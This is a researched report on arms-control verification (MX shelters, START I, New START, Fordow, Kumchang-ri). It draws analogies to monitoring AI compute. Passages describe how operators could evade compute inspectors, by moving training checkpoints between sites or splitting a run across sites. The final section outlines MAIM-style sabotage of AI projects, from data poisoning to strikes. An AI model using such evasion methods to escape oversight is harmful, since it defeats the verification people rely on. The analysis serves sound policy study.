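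Two years later the two governments outlined a new agreement at Vladivostok that would limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. *Vladivostok and Beyond* (Firmage and Henry, 1975) explains that mobile missiles were legal but counted toward this limit. The United States added its own understanding that these missiles had to stand in the open, on trucks or railroad cars, where satellites could see them. That would have made them countable, but also easier to find and attack.

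SALT II put the problem off with a temporary ban. Its Protocol, reprinted in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBM launchers or test-firing missiles from them. The ban was due to end on 31 December 1981, four years before the treaty itself. An agreed statement in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* placed mobile launchers under the same limits as other ICBM launchers after that date, unless the two sides agreed not to deploy them. Only mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs were banned for the life of the treaty. The temporary ban did little to constrain the United States because the mobile missile it was planning would not be ready until the mid-1980s.

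### How the MX shelters would have worked

That missile was the MX, which carried ten warheads, the most that SALT II allowed on a new ICBM. American planners feared that accurate Soviet missiles could soon destroy most of the Minuteman silos in a surprise attack. In September 1979 President Jimmy Carter chose to hide 200 MX missiles among about 4,600 concrete shelters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah.

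Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. A very large transporter would visit the shelters in turn and leave the missile in one. At the others, the crew would go through the same motions with decoys that imitated the missile's weight and other signs of its presence. An attacker would know where all 23 shelters were but would have to hit every one to be sure of destroying the missile, using 23 warheads to destroy the ten it carried.

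SALT II would have limited each side to 820 launchers for ICBMs with several warheads, and each of those missiles to ten warheads, so the Soviet Union could have had at most 8,200 warheads on them. It would have needed at least 56% of those warheads to fire one at each of the 4,600 shelters.

The same shelters could also have hidden extra missiles, so the designers added several features for Soviet satellites:

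- Crews would assemble each missile and its transporter in the open, at a known place.
- A special road would lead from there to the clusters. The loaded transporter was too large and heavy for ordinary roads, and crews would block the entrance to a cluster once its missile was inside.
- The shelter roofs would have ports that crews could open from time to time, so that satellites could check that a cluster held no more than one missile. The crew would then close the ports and shuffle the missile again.

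Soviet analysts could therefore check the number of missiles in each cluster without learning where the missile would be the next day. To cheat, the United States would have had to bring a second missile past the barrier and keep it hidden whenever the ports were open.

### Was the shelter plan itself deliberate concealment?

The plan was designed to stop Soviet sensors from finding the missiles. But SALT II kept SALT I's rule that deliberate concealment was illegal only if it impeded verification. American officials argued that hiding a launcher's position within its cluster didn't impede verification, because the treaty limited only the number of launchers, which anyone could still verify.

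Soviet officials said the plan would violate the treaty. Their concern about concealment was reasonable, because while the ports were closed they would have had to rely on the barriers and their own view of the roads. The American argument was sound only if the ports and barriers worked as promised, and nobody had yet built them at this scale.

The Soviet Union also objected that the shelters could be considered launchers. SALT II banned new fixed ICBM launchers, and under its counting rules, if one launcher of a type had held an ICBM, every launcher of that type counted. If the shelters were launchers, all 4,600 would count, including the empty ones. That was about twice the 2,250 missile launchers and bombers that each side could have in total from 1981. The United States answered that the launcher was the equipment that traveled with the missile, and the shelter was only a garage. This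 was easier to argue for the horizontal shelters that Carter chose than for the vertical shafts planners had considered earlier, which would have looked very much like silos.

Neither dispute was settled, because President Ronald Reagan canceled the shelters in October 1981. His stated reason was that the Soviet Union could build more missiles as quickly and cheaply as the United States could build shelters. People in Nevada and Utah had objected to losing land and water, and the Mormon Church had come out against the plan in May 1981. The Carter administration had estimated the cost at about $33 billion.

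The SALT II treaty was part of the answer to this serious weakness. The United States could work out how many shelters it needed only if Soviet warheads were capped, since otherwise each new shelter might just lead the Soviets to add another warhead. But the Senate never approved the treaty, and Reagan had campaigned against it. Although the United States had been trying to get away from silos like the ones that held its Minuteman missiles, it eventually put 50 MX missiles in them.

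### START I: counting missiles from the factory onward

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991, the Soviet Union had already put SS-25 missiles on trucks and SS-24 missiles on trains. The United States was planning to put MX missiles on trains but never did. The treaty therefore had to count mobile missiles that already existed, and nearly all of its rules for them applied in practice only to the Soviet Union.

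Under the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, a new ICBM became subject to the limits when it first left its production plant. Inspectors could stay permanently at plants that made missiles for mobile launchers and check the containers and vehicles coming out. Each of these missiles had a unique identifier. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* also required both sides to list their existing missiles, with the identifier and location of each, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect.

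The treaty also limited spares, since a government might otherwise keep a second force in storage. Each side could have up to 250 ICBMs of mobile types that were not on deployed launchers, and up to 110 spare mobile launchers. Storage sites for a missile type had to be at least 100 km from the areas where its launchers patrolled, so that a crew couldn't fetch an extra missile unnoticed.

Negotiators avoided arguments about empty launchers by counting every deployed launcher as if it held one missile. This rule applied even if the owner had removed the missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams of their facilities but agreed not to make them public.

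### Where a launcher could go

Truck-mounted launchers had to be based in restricted areas of up to 5 km², with at most ten launchers in each. Each restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 km², slightly smaller than England, where crews could train with the launchers and hide them.

Under START I, the garages in a restricted area could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. This would have ruled out the MX plan, which had 23 shelters for each launcher. The treaty instead let owners protect missiles by driving them away.

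The treaty distinguished four kinds of movement. A routine movement was for training, maintenance or testing and ended where it began, while a relocation was a one-way trip, usually to another declared facility, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*. Both sides could also disperse their launchers, either as an exercise or as a real precaution. For trucks, the rules were:

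| Movement | Notice to the other side | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Routine movement | None listed | Stay inside the deployment area |
| Relocation | At least 24 hours before departure, and within 48 hours after arrival | 25 days; no more than 15% of launchers at once, or five if that is more |
| Exercise dispersal | Within 18 hours after it begins | 30 days; no more than twice in two calendar years |
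| Operational dispersal | Within 18 hours after it begins | No limit on number, length or launchers involved |

A truck could therefore leave its garage without warning. If one warhead disabled any launcher within 5 km, an area of about 79 km², an attacker who knew only the deployment area would need at least 1,600 warheads to cover it. That is about a third of the 4,900 that START I allowed on each side's long-range missiles. Trucks that kept to roads would be easier to hit, but the estimate still shows how much protection a secret position can give.

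Even when a truck left its deployment area to relocate, its owner did not have to reveal the truck's position during the trip. The notice sent after arrival had to list the truck's positions along the way, with at least one for every four days of travel. The other side could then check the trip against its own satellite images, but it received the positions too late to use them to attack the truck on the road.

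### How each side checked the total

Either side could ask the other to show its launchers. The other side then had up to 12 hours to open the garage roofs in the chosen restricted areas and move the launcher trucks beside the garages or halfway out. The trucks had to stay there, unconcealed, until 18 hours after the request. Each side could make up to seven requests a year, including those for trains and bombers, but no more than two for the same missile base.

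One request could cover no more than 10% of the host's truck-mounted launchers. If the host had 300, the other side could see up to 30 per request and 210 in a year. Launchers out on the road did not have to return for the display.

When some launchers had not returned from an exercise, the host told inspectors how many were absent and either gave the location of each one or arranged transport for the inspectors. If a base had declared 36 launchers and six were still away, inspectors should find no more than 30 there. A thirty-first would be a violation, even if nobody had known where all 36 were during the exercise.

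The other side can verify the total number of missiles while the position of any one missile at a given moment stays secret. This takes a lot of cooperation, because satellite images alone can't show whether a missile truck in a new place was declared and has moved, or was never declared.

### What START I let its parties hide

START I banned concealment that impeded verification by national technical means, even if it wasn't deliberate. The SALT treaties had banned only deliberate concealment. But START I exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and allowed environmental shelters over strategic weapons, although similar shelters over Minuteman silos had caused years of argument in the 1970s.

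The exemption was possible because the treaty no longer relied on satellites alone. A camouflage net over a truck in a forest hid the missile's position, but the missile had already been counted and given an identifier. The treaty still banned concealment at test ranges, where the other side needed to see which missile belonged to which launcher. START I also banned underground facilities that ballistic missile submarines could enter, presumably because satellites could not count submarines inside them.

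In a crisis, a government could go much further by carrying out an operational dispersal, during which it could suspend inspections, displays and most notices for as long as it liked. It had to give its reasons, and normal checks resumed within days of the dispersal ending. The other side then had 30 days to request two extra displays. The negotiators evidently accepted that a state expecting an attack would stop cooperating anyway, so they gave it a legal way to suspend cooperation and resume it afterwards.

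This was a calculated risk. Missiles take a long time to build, and any that a government added during a dispersal would still exist when the inspectors returned. A training run, however, can finish in a month, and its main product is a file that is easy to copy. An AI agreement that suspended inspections in an emergency would need a way to reconstruct what the chips had done in the meantime.

### What lapsed with New START

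START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It kept unique identifiers, regular data exchanges, inspections (up to 18 a year) and a ban on concealment that exempted missile bases. It dropped the 5 km² restricted areas, the displays of trucks with their garage roofs open, and the permanent inspectors at the factory gate, all of which had mostly burdened Russia.

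New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of its verification had already stopped. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty's expiry ended both sides' legal obligations to keep to those limits, exchange data and accept inspections. It also ended their obligations not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

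Both countries still have satellites, but a photograph of nine launchers at a Russian base is much less useful without a declaration of how many should be there. Analysts can still estimate the total, but they can no longer check the owner's declared figures against what the photographs show.

### Does the principle work for computing?

Much of the START I treaty would carry over to AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory, and owners could report transfers between declared sites. A government might also share the coordinates of these sites with the other parties without publishing them, which would help if it feared a third country more than its treaty partners.

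The same error rate matters more with chips than with missiles, though. Losing track of one missile in 300 leaves one missile unaccounted for, while the same error rate across the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would leave some 67,000 unaccounted for, about four times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. The chip factories are also mostly in Taiwan, so the United States and China couldn't arrange the monitoring between themselves, as the two parties to START I did.

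Moving the chips would be a poor way to protect them. A 50 MW site has several thousand servers, which would take days or weeks to move. Unlike an MX missile in its shelter, the servers would often give away their new location by their heat.

If the agreement followed START I's rule for empty launchers and counted every declared hall as full, inspectors wouldn't have to keep checking which ones were occupied. But a government with 20 full halls and 20 empty reserves would then use up twice as much of its allowance, so it would have little reason to build the reserves. To make the reserves worthwhile, the agreement would have to count the chips instead and inspect the empty halls, as the MX plan did with its roof ports.

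The biggest difference is that computing work can move while the chips stay put. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the saved state of a training run is roughly 30 terabytes, including the extra values the training method keeps for each parameter. A network carrying 400 terabits per second, the capacity Microsoft claims for its long-distance links, could send that in 0.6 seconds. At 1 terabit per second, it would take four minutes. With the 12 hours' notice of a START I display, an operator could move a forbidden run to another site and have ordinary customers' work running on the chips long before inspectors arrived.

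This matters a great deal if the agreement limits training, but not if it only limits the number of chips, since the owner could then keep its workloads secret.

Suppose no one may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100,000 of them would reach the limit in 29 days. An operator could do a fifth of the work at each of five sites, and inspectors who saw the records of only one site would find 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the limit.

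Inspectors could respond by collecting tamper-resistant records from every declared site and adding up the operations recorded, much as they added absent launchers to those at the base. They wouldn't need to know which site was doing which job at any moment. But the total would include permitted work, so to apply the limit, inspectors would have to know which operations belonged to the same training run. The methods for checking that are not yet reliable against a determined cheat.

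## Underground nuclear sites under inspection: Fordow and Kumchang-ri

Treaty partners could check each other's missiles by looking at silo doors or asking the other side to drive a truck out of its garage. A factory under a mountain can't be brought into the open, so inspectors have to go inside. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, about 20 km north of the city of Qom, and said it was protecting the plant from air attack. North Korea dug a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni) that American officials suspected was a secret nuclear site. Inspectors eventually entered both sites and found the plant Iran had described at Fordow and empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

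The inspectors at Fordow came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and facilities to the agency and let it check them. Enrichment plants need especially close checks because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for both power reactors and bombs. The centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%.

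### Iran's reasons for building inside a mountain

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about Fordow in a letter dated 21 September 2009. Four days later the United States, Britain and France made the plant public, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* recounts. Western officials said Iran had written only because it knew they had found the site, while Iran said it had volunteered the information.

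In a second letter, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran gave its reasons in more detail. Iran wrote that threats of attack had grown, so the government had prepared "contingency centers" for various organizations. Because the main enrichment plant, at Natanz, was among the threatened targets, Iran's atomic energy organization asked for one of these centers so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. The organization received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007.

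Iran's fear of an attack on Natanz was reasonable, and a reserve plant under rock is a natural response to it. Israel had bombed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, American and Israeli politicians had openly discussed attacking Natanz, and the United States and Israel both attacked it in 2025.

But Iran's reasons for burying the plant don't explain why it kept it secret for at least 20 months. The most charitable explanation is that a tunnel is easiest to destroy before it is finished. A government that expects an attack therefore has a reason to keep the tunnel secret until the rock and doors offer some protection, but the agency's rules made no exception for this.

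### When was the declaration due?

The deadline for submitting design information is in Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements that accompany each country's safeguards agreement. The original version normally set it at 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. By then a government could have finished most of the building. The agency introduced a modified version in 1992, after missing much of Iraq's nuclear program. Under modified Code 3.1, a government must submit preliminary plans as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorizes construction, whichever comes first, and then fuller plans as the design develops.

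Iran accepted the modified code in 2003. In March 2007 it announced a return to the original version because its parliament had never ratified the change. In March 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser answered that a state can't suspend these arrangements without the agency's agreement. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* makes the same argument.

Iran planned to start the plant in 2011. If the first uranium had arrived on 1 January of that year, the original code would have required design information by early July 2010, and Iran's letter would have been more than nine months early. Under the modified code, the letter was at least 20 months late, even if Iran decided to build the plant on the last day of 2007.

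The date of Iran's decision to build the plant also matters. Iran says it decided in 2007, but several governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified code. If Iran had also decided to build by then, it broke a rule it recognized at the time, and the argument over suspension would no longer help it.

Satellite images couldn't establish Fordow's original purpose. They showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, but Iran said the site had started as a general-purpose shelter, and a tunnel looks the same from above whatever its planned use. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see the original drawings and to interview the designers and the project manager.

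The agency found that Iran had broken its obligations even by the dates Iran gave. The agency's legal argument seems stronger than Iran's, since Iran had made the arrangement with the agency and was trying to withdraw from part of it unilaterally. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code, which removed most of the remaining doubt about Iran's future obligations (UN Security Council, 2011).

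The late notice also made the agency less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants. The agency had no specific evidence of another one, but it could no longer assume that Iran would report one in time.

For a buried data center, a deadline counted back from chip delivery would have the same flaw as the original code. Inspectors would arrive after builders had finished the halls and covered or sealed any extra chambers.

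### What the depth and the centrifuges suggested

The agency's 2009 report does not give Fordow's depth. Press estimates have mostly ranged from 60 to 90 m of rock. The difference matters to an attacker because the largest American bunker-busting bomb, the GBU-57, can reportedly penetrate about 60 m of ground, and probably less in hard rock. But one can infer little about a government's intentions from a site's depth, because both a reserve plant and a secret bomb plant have to be deep to survive an attack.

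The number of centrifuges caused more suspicion. Inspectors found that Iran was building the plant for 16 cascades, or connected groups of centrifuges, holding about 3,000 machines in total. Each cascade at Natanz had 164 machines, so 16 cascades of that size would hold 2,624. Iran eventually installed about 2,700 at Fordow.

Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units. One of Iran's early IR-1 centrifuges produced a little under one unit a year, so 3,000 of them at Fordow would produce roughly 2,500. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 units for a year's fuel, which would take Fordow at least 40 years. Making enough 90% enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, or two years at Fordow. If Iran started with uranium it had already enriched to between 3.5 and 5%, the remaining 1,200 to 1,500 units would take about six months.

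President Barack Obama said Fordow's size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program". Its size did suit a bomb program much better than a power program, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Natanz was also too small to fuel a reactor. The 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009 would have needed well over a decade to produce one year's fuel for a large reactor. Iran had described Fordow as a pilot plant and a reserve, and neither has to be large.

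Iran also told inspectors that it could refit Fordow with more advanced centrifuges, which would have raised the plant's capacity several times over without new digging. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges probably needed less than 1 MW of electricity, so the plant gave off far less heat than a 100 MW data center would.

### What inspectors could do inside the mountain

Inspectors first entered Fordow on 26 October 2009, five weeks after Iran's letter. Over two days they examined every area of the plant, photographed the pipework, took environmental samples and compared the building with the plans Iran had submitted eight days earlier. The building matched the plans. It contained support pads, pipes and cables but no centrifuges, so the inspectors knew what the halls looked like without centrifuges and could check later changes against that.

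Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% at Fordow around the start of 2012. Inspectors could now track uranium going in and coming out, use cameras and seals between visits, and sometimes arrive without warning. They also wiped surfaces to collect tiny uranium particles, whose composition shows how highly the uranium has been enriched. In 2012 they found particles at Fordow enriched to 27%, which Iran attributed to a technical fluctuation.

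In a more serious case in January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way it had not declared, and samples taken that month contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%. Crisis Group quotes the agency's complaint that Iran had made "a substantial change" relating to highly enriched uranium without telling it in advance. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the agency's account incorrect, and Iran said the particles came from unintended fluctuations. The agency then inspected the plant more often.

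The rock did little to obstruct inspectors who had access. They found a change in the pipework inside the mountain, which no satellite could have detected. But computing, unlike uranium enrichment, doesn't leave particles behind, so inspectors at a buried data center couldn't learn what the chips had done last month by wiping surfaces and would need records from the machines.

### What the 2015 deal allowed at Fordow

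Western governments had wanted Iran to close Fordow. Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with six world powers, Iran kept the site but agreed not to enrich uranium or hold any nuclear material there for 15 years. It could keep 1,044 centrifuges in one wing, some idle and the rest for making stable isotopes. Iran moved the other centrifuges to storage monitored by the agency, and inspectors could visit Fordow daily.

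The deal left the mountain's protection intact but limited what Iran could put under it. This kind of monitoring was also fairly cheap. The IAEA (2025) estimated the cost of verifying the whole deal, including the wider access that came with it, at €10.4 million a year.

Iran could easily reverse the arrangement because the halls still existed. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019. It was enriching uranium to 20% there by January 2021 and to 60% by November 2022.

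In February 2021, Iran again stopped applying modified Code 3.1, and it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places beyond a country's declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors continued to visit Fordow but lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency can't provide information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges. Until June 2025, the agency could count the machines at Fordow, but it didn't know how many new ones Iran might have sent elsewhere.

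### The American bombing and the disputed damage

Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs, each weighing more than 13 tonnes, on Fordow. According to the Pentagon, the bombers aimed at two ventilation shafts. The first bomb at each shaft was supposed to break the concrete cover so that later ones could fall through the opening and explode inside.

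If this worked, the bombs didn't have to penetrate all of the rock above the halls. A 100 MW data center cooled by outside air would be more vulnerable to the same method. Drawing in the 8,000 m³ of air per second estimated earlier, at a speed of 10 m per second, would require intake shafts with a total cross-section of about 800 m². Water cooling would require much smaller openings.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. Two days later, American media reported a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that the strikes had set the nuclear program back by only a few months. The CIA director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had delayed the whole program by one to two years.

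These estimates partly measure different things. The strikes could have wrecked Fordow's centrifuges while leaving Iran with enough uranium and spare machines to start again elsewhere. Iran formally acknowledged heavy damage in July 2025, according to Ynet's *Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran*. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have also said the country stopped enriching because of damage at Natanz and Fordow. They had an obvious reason to tell this to governments that might bomb again. According to the same article, Iran's stock of 60% uranium likely survived.

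In February 2026, Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* said that the attacks were believed to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. No independent observer has been inside Fordow to check. Centrifuges spin so fast that shock or a sudden loss of power can ruin them, so the plant may be useless even if the hall is still standing. Servers are less fragile, so a similar attack might leave more of them working.

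### How the inspectors lost access

The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

Iran let inspectors visit most of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, but gave them no access to Fordow or any other damaged site, and no report on the uranium there. Satellites continued to record activity at Fordow, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) says the agency couldn't confirm its purpose. Workers might have been clearing rubble, recovering equipment or sealing the tunnels against another strike.

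The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The agency's June report describes damage that year at Natanz, near the Bushehr power reactor and at a heavy water plant, but none at Fordow. Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that satellite images from the summer showed little movement at Fordow.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June, but Iran gave the agency no information about its other declared facilities. Before the 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency no longer knows where this material is. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists Fordow among the places where some of it may be buried.

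In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*. The agency was more conciliatory in its next report, in November. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited Bushehr again in September, but no other site.

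### Does the threat of attack justify refusing inspectors?

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks, and inconsistent with its essential security. It added that further cooperation would be possible if the threats ended.

This argument has considerable merit. Inspectors had known Fordow's layout for more than 15 years, and the United States bombed it anyway. A new inspection would show which halls had survived, which tunnels were passable and where the uranium was, all of which an attacker would want to know before deciding whether to strike again. The agency tries to keep such details confidential, but Iran has to trust that it will succeed. Iran's fear was hardly a pretext, since the second round of attacks came less than four weeks after its letter.

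However, it is unclear how much the inspections helped the attackers. Several governments gave the agency extensive details of Fordow's design in 2009, and inspectors found that the building was consistent with them. Foreign intelligence services evidently knew a lot about the plant before any inspector entered it. Inspections probably reveal more after an attack, when nobody outside knows what still works.

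The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, answered that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats. If it could, almost any country with a powerful enemy could opt out of inspections. The agency offered to discuss procedures that would take Iran's security concerns into account but maintained that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

START I let a party suspend inspections in a crisis and set out how they would resume. Iran's safeguards agreement contains no such procedure, so Iran and the IAEA had to negotiate one in Cairo after the bombing, and that arrangement lasted ten weeks. Iran's security argument seems strong enough to justify a pause and tight restrictions on who sees the results. It is a much weaker reason to keep inspectors out indefinitely, because the missing uranium also gives Iran's enemies a reason to attack.

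### Pickaxe Mountain and other uninspected tunnels

Iran began building another underground complex in 2020, in a mountain near Natanz that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran said the site would house a plant for making centrifuges. Inspectors have never visited, and neither Israel nor the United States bombed it in June 2025.

Analysts cited in Arab News' *Is Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* estimate that parts of the Pickaxe Mountain site lie 80 to 100 m under granite. Some say it may be deeper than Fordow, while another expert calls it significantly deeper. The difference may be negligible if Fordow is 90 m down, but Pickaxe could be much harder to destroy if Fordow is 60 m down.

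Satellites have followed the construction closely. In September, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reported more building work in 2026 than in any earlier year. According to Gulf News, the images show stronger entrances, new paving and the removal of excavated rock. The analysts saw no sign of an operating enrichment plant, but they couldn't confirm or rule out an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside.

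The 2025 attacks are weak evidence that Iran would be safer keeping inspectors out, even though the attackers hit the inspected enrichment plants and spared the uninspected Pickaxe Mountain. They may have left Pickaxe alone because it was too deep or because nothing important was happening there yet. Trump repeatedly threatened to bomb it in 2026, partly because of what he thought might be inside. An inspection that found no centrifuges would have made that threat harder to justify.

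Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the Israeli attacks began that morning. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know the plant's condition or exact location. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in the tunnels under Isfahan. If Iran had submitted plans when it decided to build the plant, the agency would at least know where to look.

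More such cases are likely. In late November, i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) described another complex whose purpose could not be determined from the images.

### What made Kumchang-ri look like a nuclear site

The United States suspected Kumchang-ri because of the kinds of evidence that would also point to a buried data center. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction in 1989. The builders belonged to the military unit that had built North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. They had removed a vast amount of soil, and some analysts thought that dams and pipelines at the site were part of a reactor's cooling system.

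The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* puts the excavation at 400,000 m³ and says it could have held a 200 MW reactor. By the earlier estimate, the excavation would also have been about the right size for a 100 MW data center. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed the site would soon produce enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

In the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea had promised to freeze its nuclear program in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. A secret reactor would have broken that promise, and some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the oil. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear but said it served national security. It initially claimed that the tunnels were for storing food, according to NTI.

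### What Americans found there

A team of 14 Americans spent three days at Kumchang-ri, starting on 20 May 1999. According to the State Department's statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex and crossed them several times by a route it chose itself. Most of the tunnels were still bare rock. The team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to hide part of the complex.

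The measurements let specialists compare the tunnels with the buildings that a nuclear program would need. The specialists concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from used fuel. However, it could later hold such a facility with substantial modifications.

Skeptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment before the visit. Satellites had detected more vehicles and people at the site in the period leading up to it, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The State Department's spokesman replied that construction was not far enough along for nuclear equipment to have been installed. His answer is convincing, since a removed reactor would have left foundations and fittings behind. North Korea's news agency said the visit to "nothing but an empty tunnel"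 had embarrassed the United States, the Acronym Institute reports.

A second team visited in May 2000. The U.S. State Department reported that North Korea gave the team unhampered access and that the site had not changed (*State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

Empty tunnels would be less reassuring under an AI agreement. A reactor needs a specially shaped chamber, heavy shielding and years of construction, so a tunnel's dimensions can help rule one out, but server racks fit into almost any dry tunnel with enough power and cooling. North Korea also had more than two months between agreeing to the first visit and receiving it, which is long enough for an operator to empty a large data center.

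### What access to Kumchang-ri cost

The United States and North Korea negotiated for four months before agreeing on a visit to Kumchang-ri. North Korea first demanded $300 million, but American officials refused to pay for access. In the *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* of 16 March 1999, both sides reaffirmed the Agreed Framework. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, the deal gave the United States "satisfactory access" and further visits. In return, the United States promised a step toward better relations, which it later took through a project to help North Korea grow more potatoes.

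The total price depends on whether food aid was part of the deal. The United States donated 600,000 tons in 1999, worth about $300 million by NTI's estimate, the amount North Korea had originally demanded. Washington insisted that the aid was purely humanitarian, but press reports described a confidential document promising food in exchange for the visit. The timing also looks suspicious, because the largest donation, 400,000 tons, was announced on 17 May, the day before the team set out.

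But the United States had already donated 500,000 tons in 1998, during North Korea's famine, and might have given a similar amount in 1999 without any visit. If only the extra 100,000 tons was payment for access, that access cost about $50 million at the same price per ton. That is a high price for inspecting empty tunnels, though the visits also helped preserve the Agreed Framework for a while. Another drawback of paying for access is that a government could dig suspicious tunnels in order to sell visits to them. It would have less opportunity to do so under a treaty that already gives inspectors a right to visit.

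The United States learned nothing from the visits about sites it had not asked to see. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

Kumchang-ri has never entirely escaped suspicion. A North Korean defector claimed that its tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 km away, which seems implausibly far. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) also uses the name Kumchang-ni for one of two places where North Korea has reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Those tests took place outdoors, so they don't show that anyone converted the tunnels. NTI lists the current status of the underground site as unknown.

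## Deterrence proposals that need data centers to stay exposed

A government can bury a site and still allow others to check it, as happened at Fordow. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would still object to burial, because a data center inside a mountain is harder to disable even if its owner has declared it.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of such a system could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. Either risk would give other states a reason to stop the project early.

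In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider the most plausible route to superintelligence to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and so speed up the design of their successors. They treat a huge fleet of AIs doing this as a clear case for sabotage.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival's intelligence agency would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt the training data or the model, leaving the developer with a disappointing system and perhaps no idea why. If that failed, the rival could openly hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centers would come next, although Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

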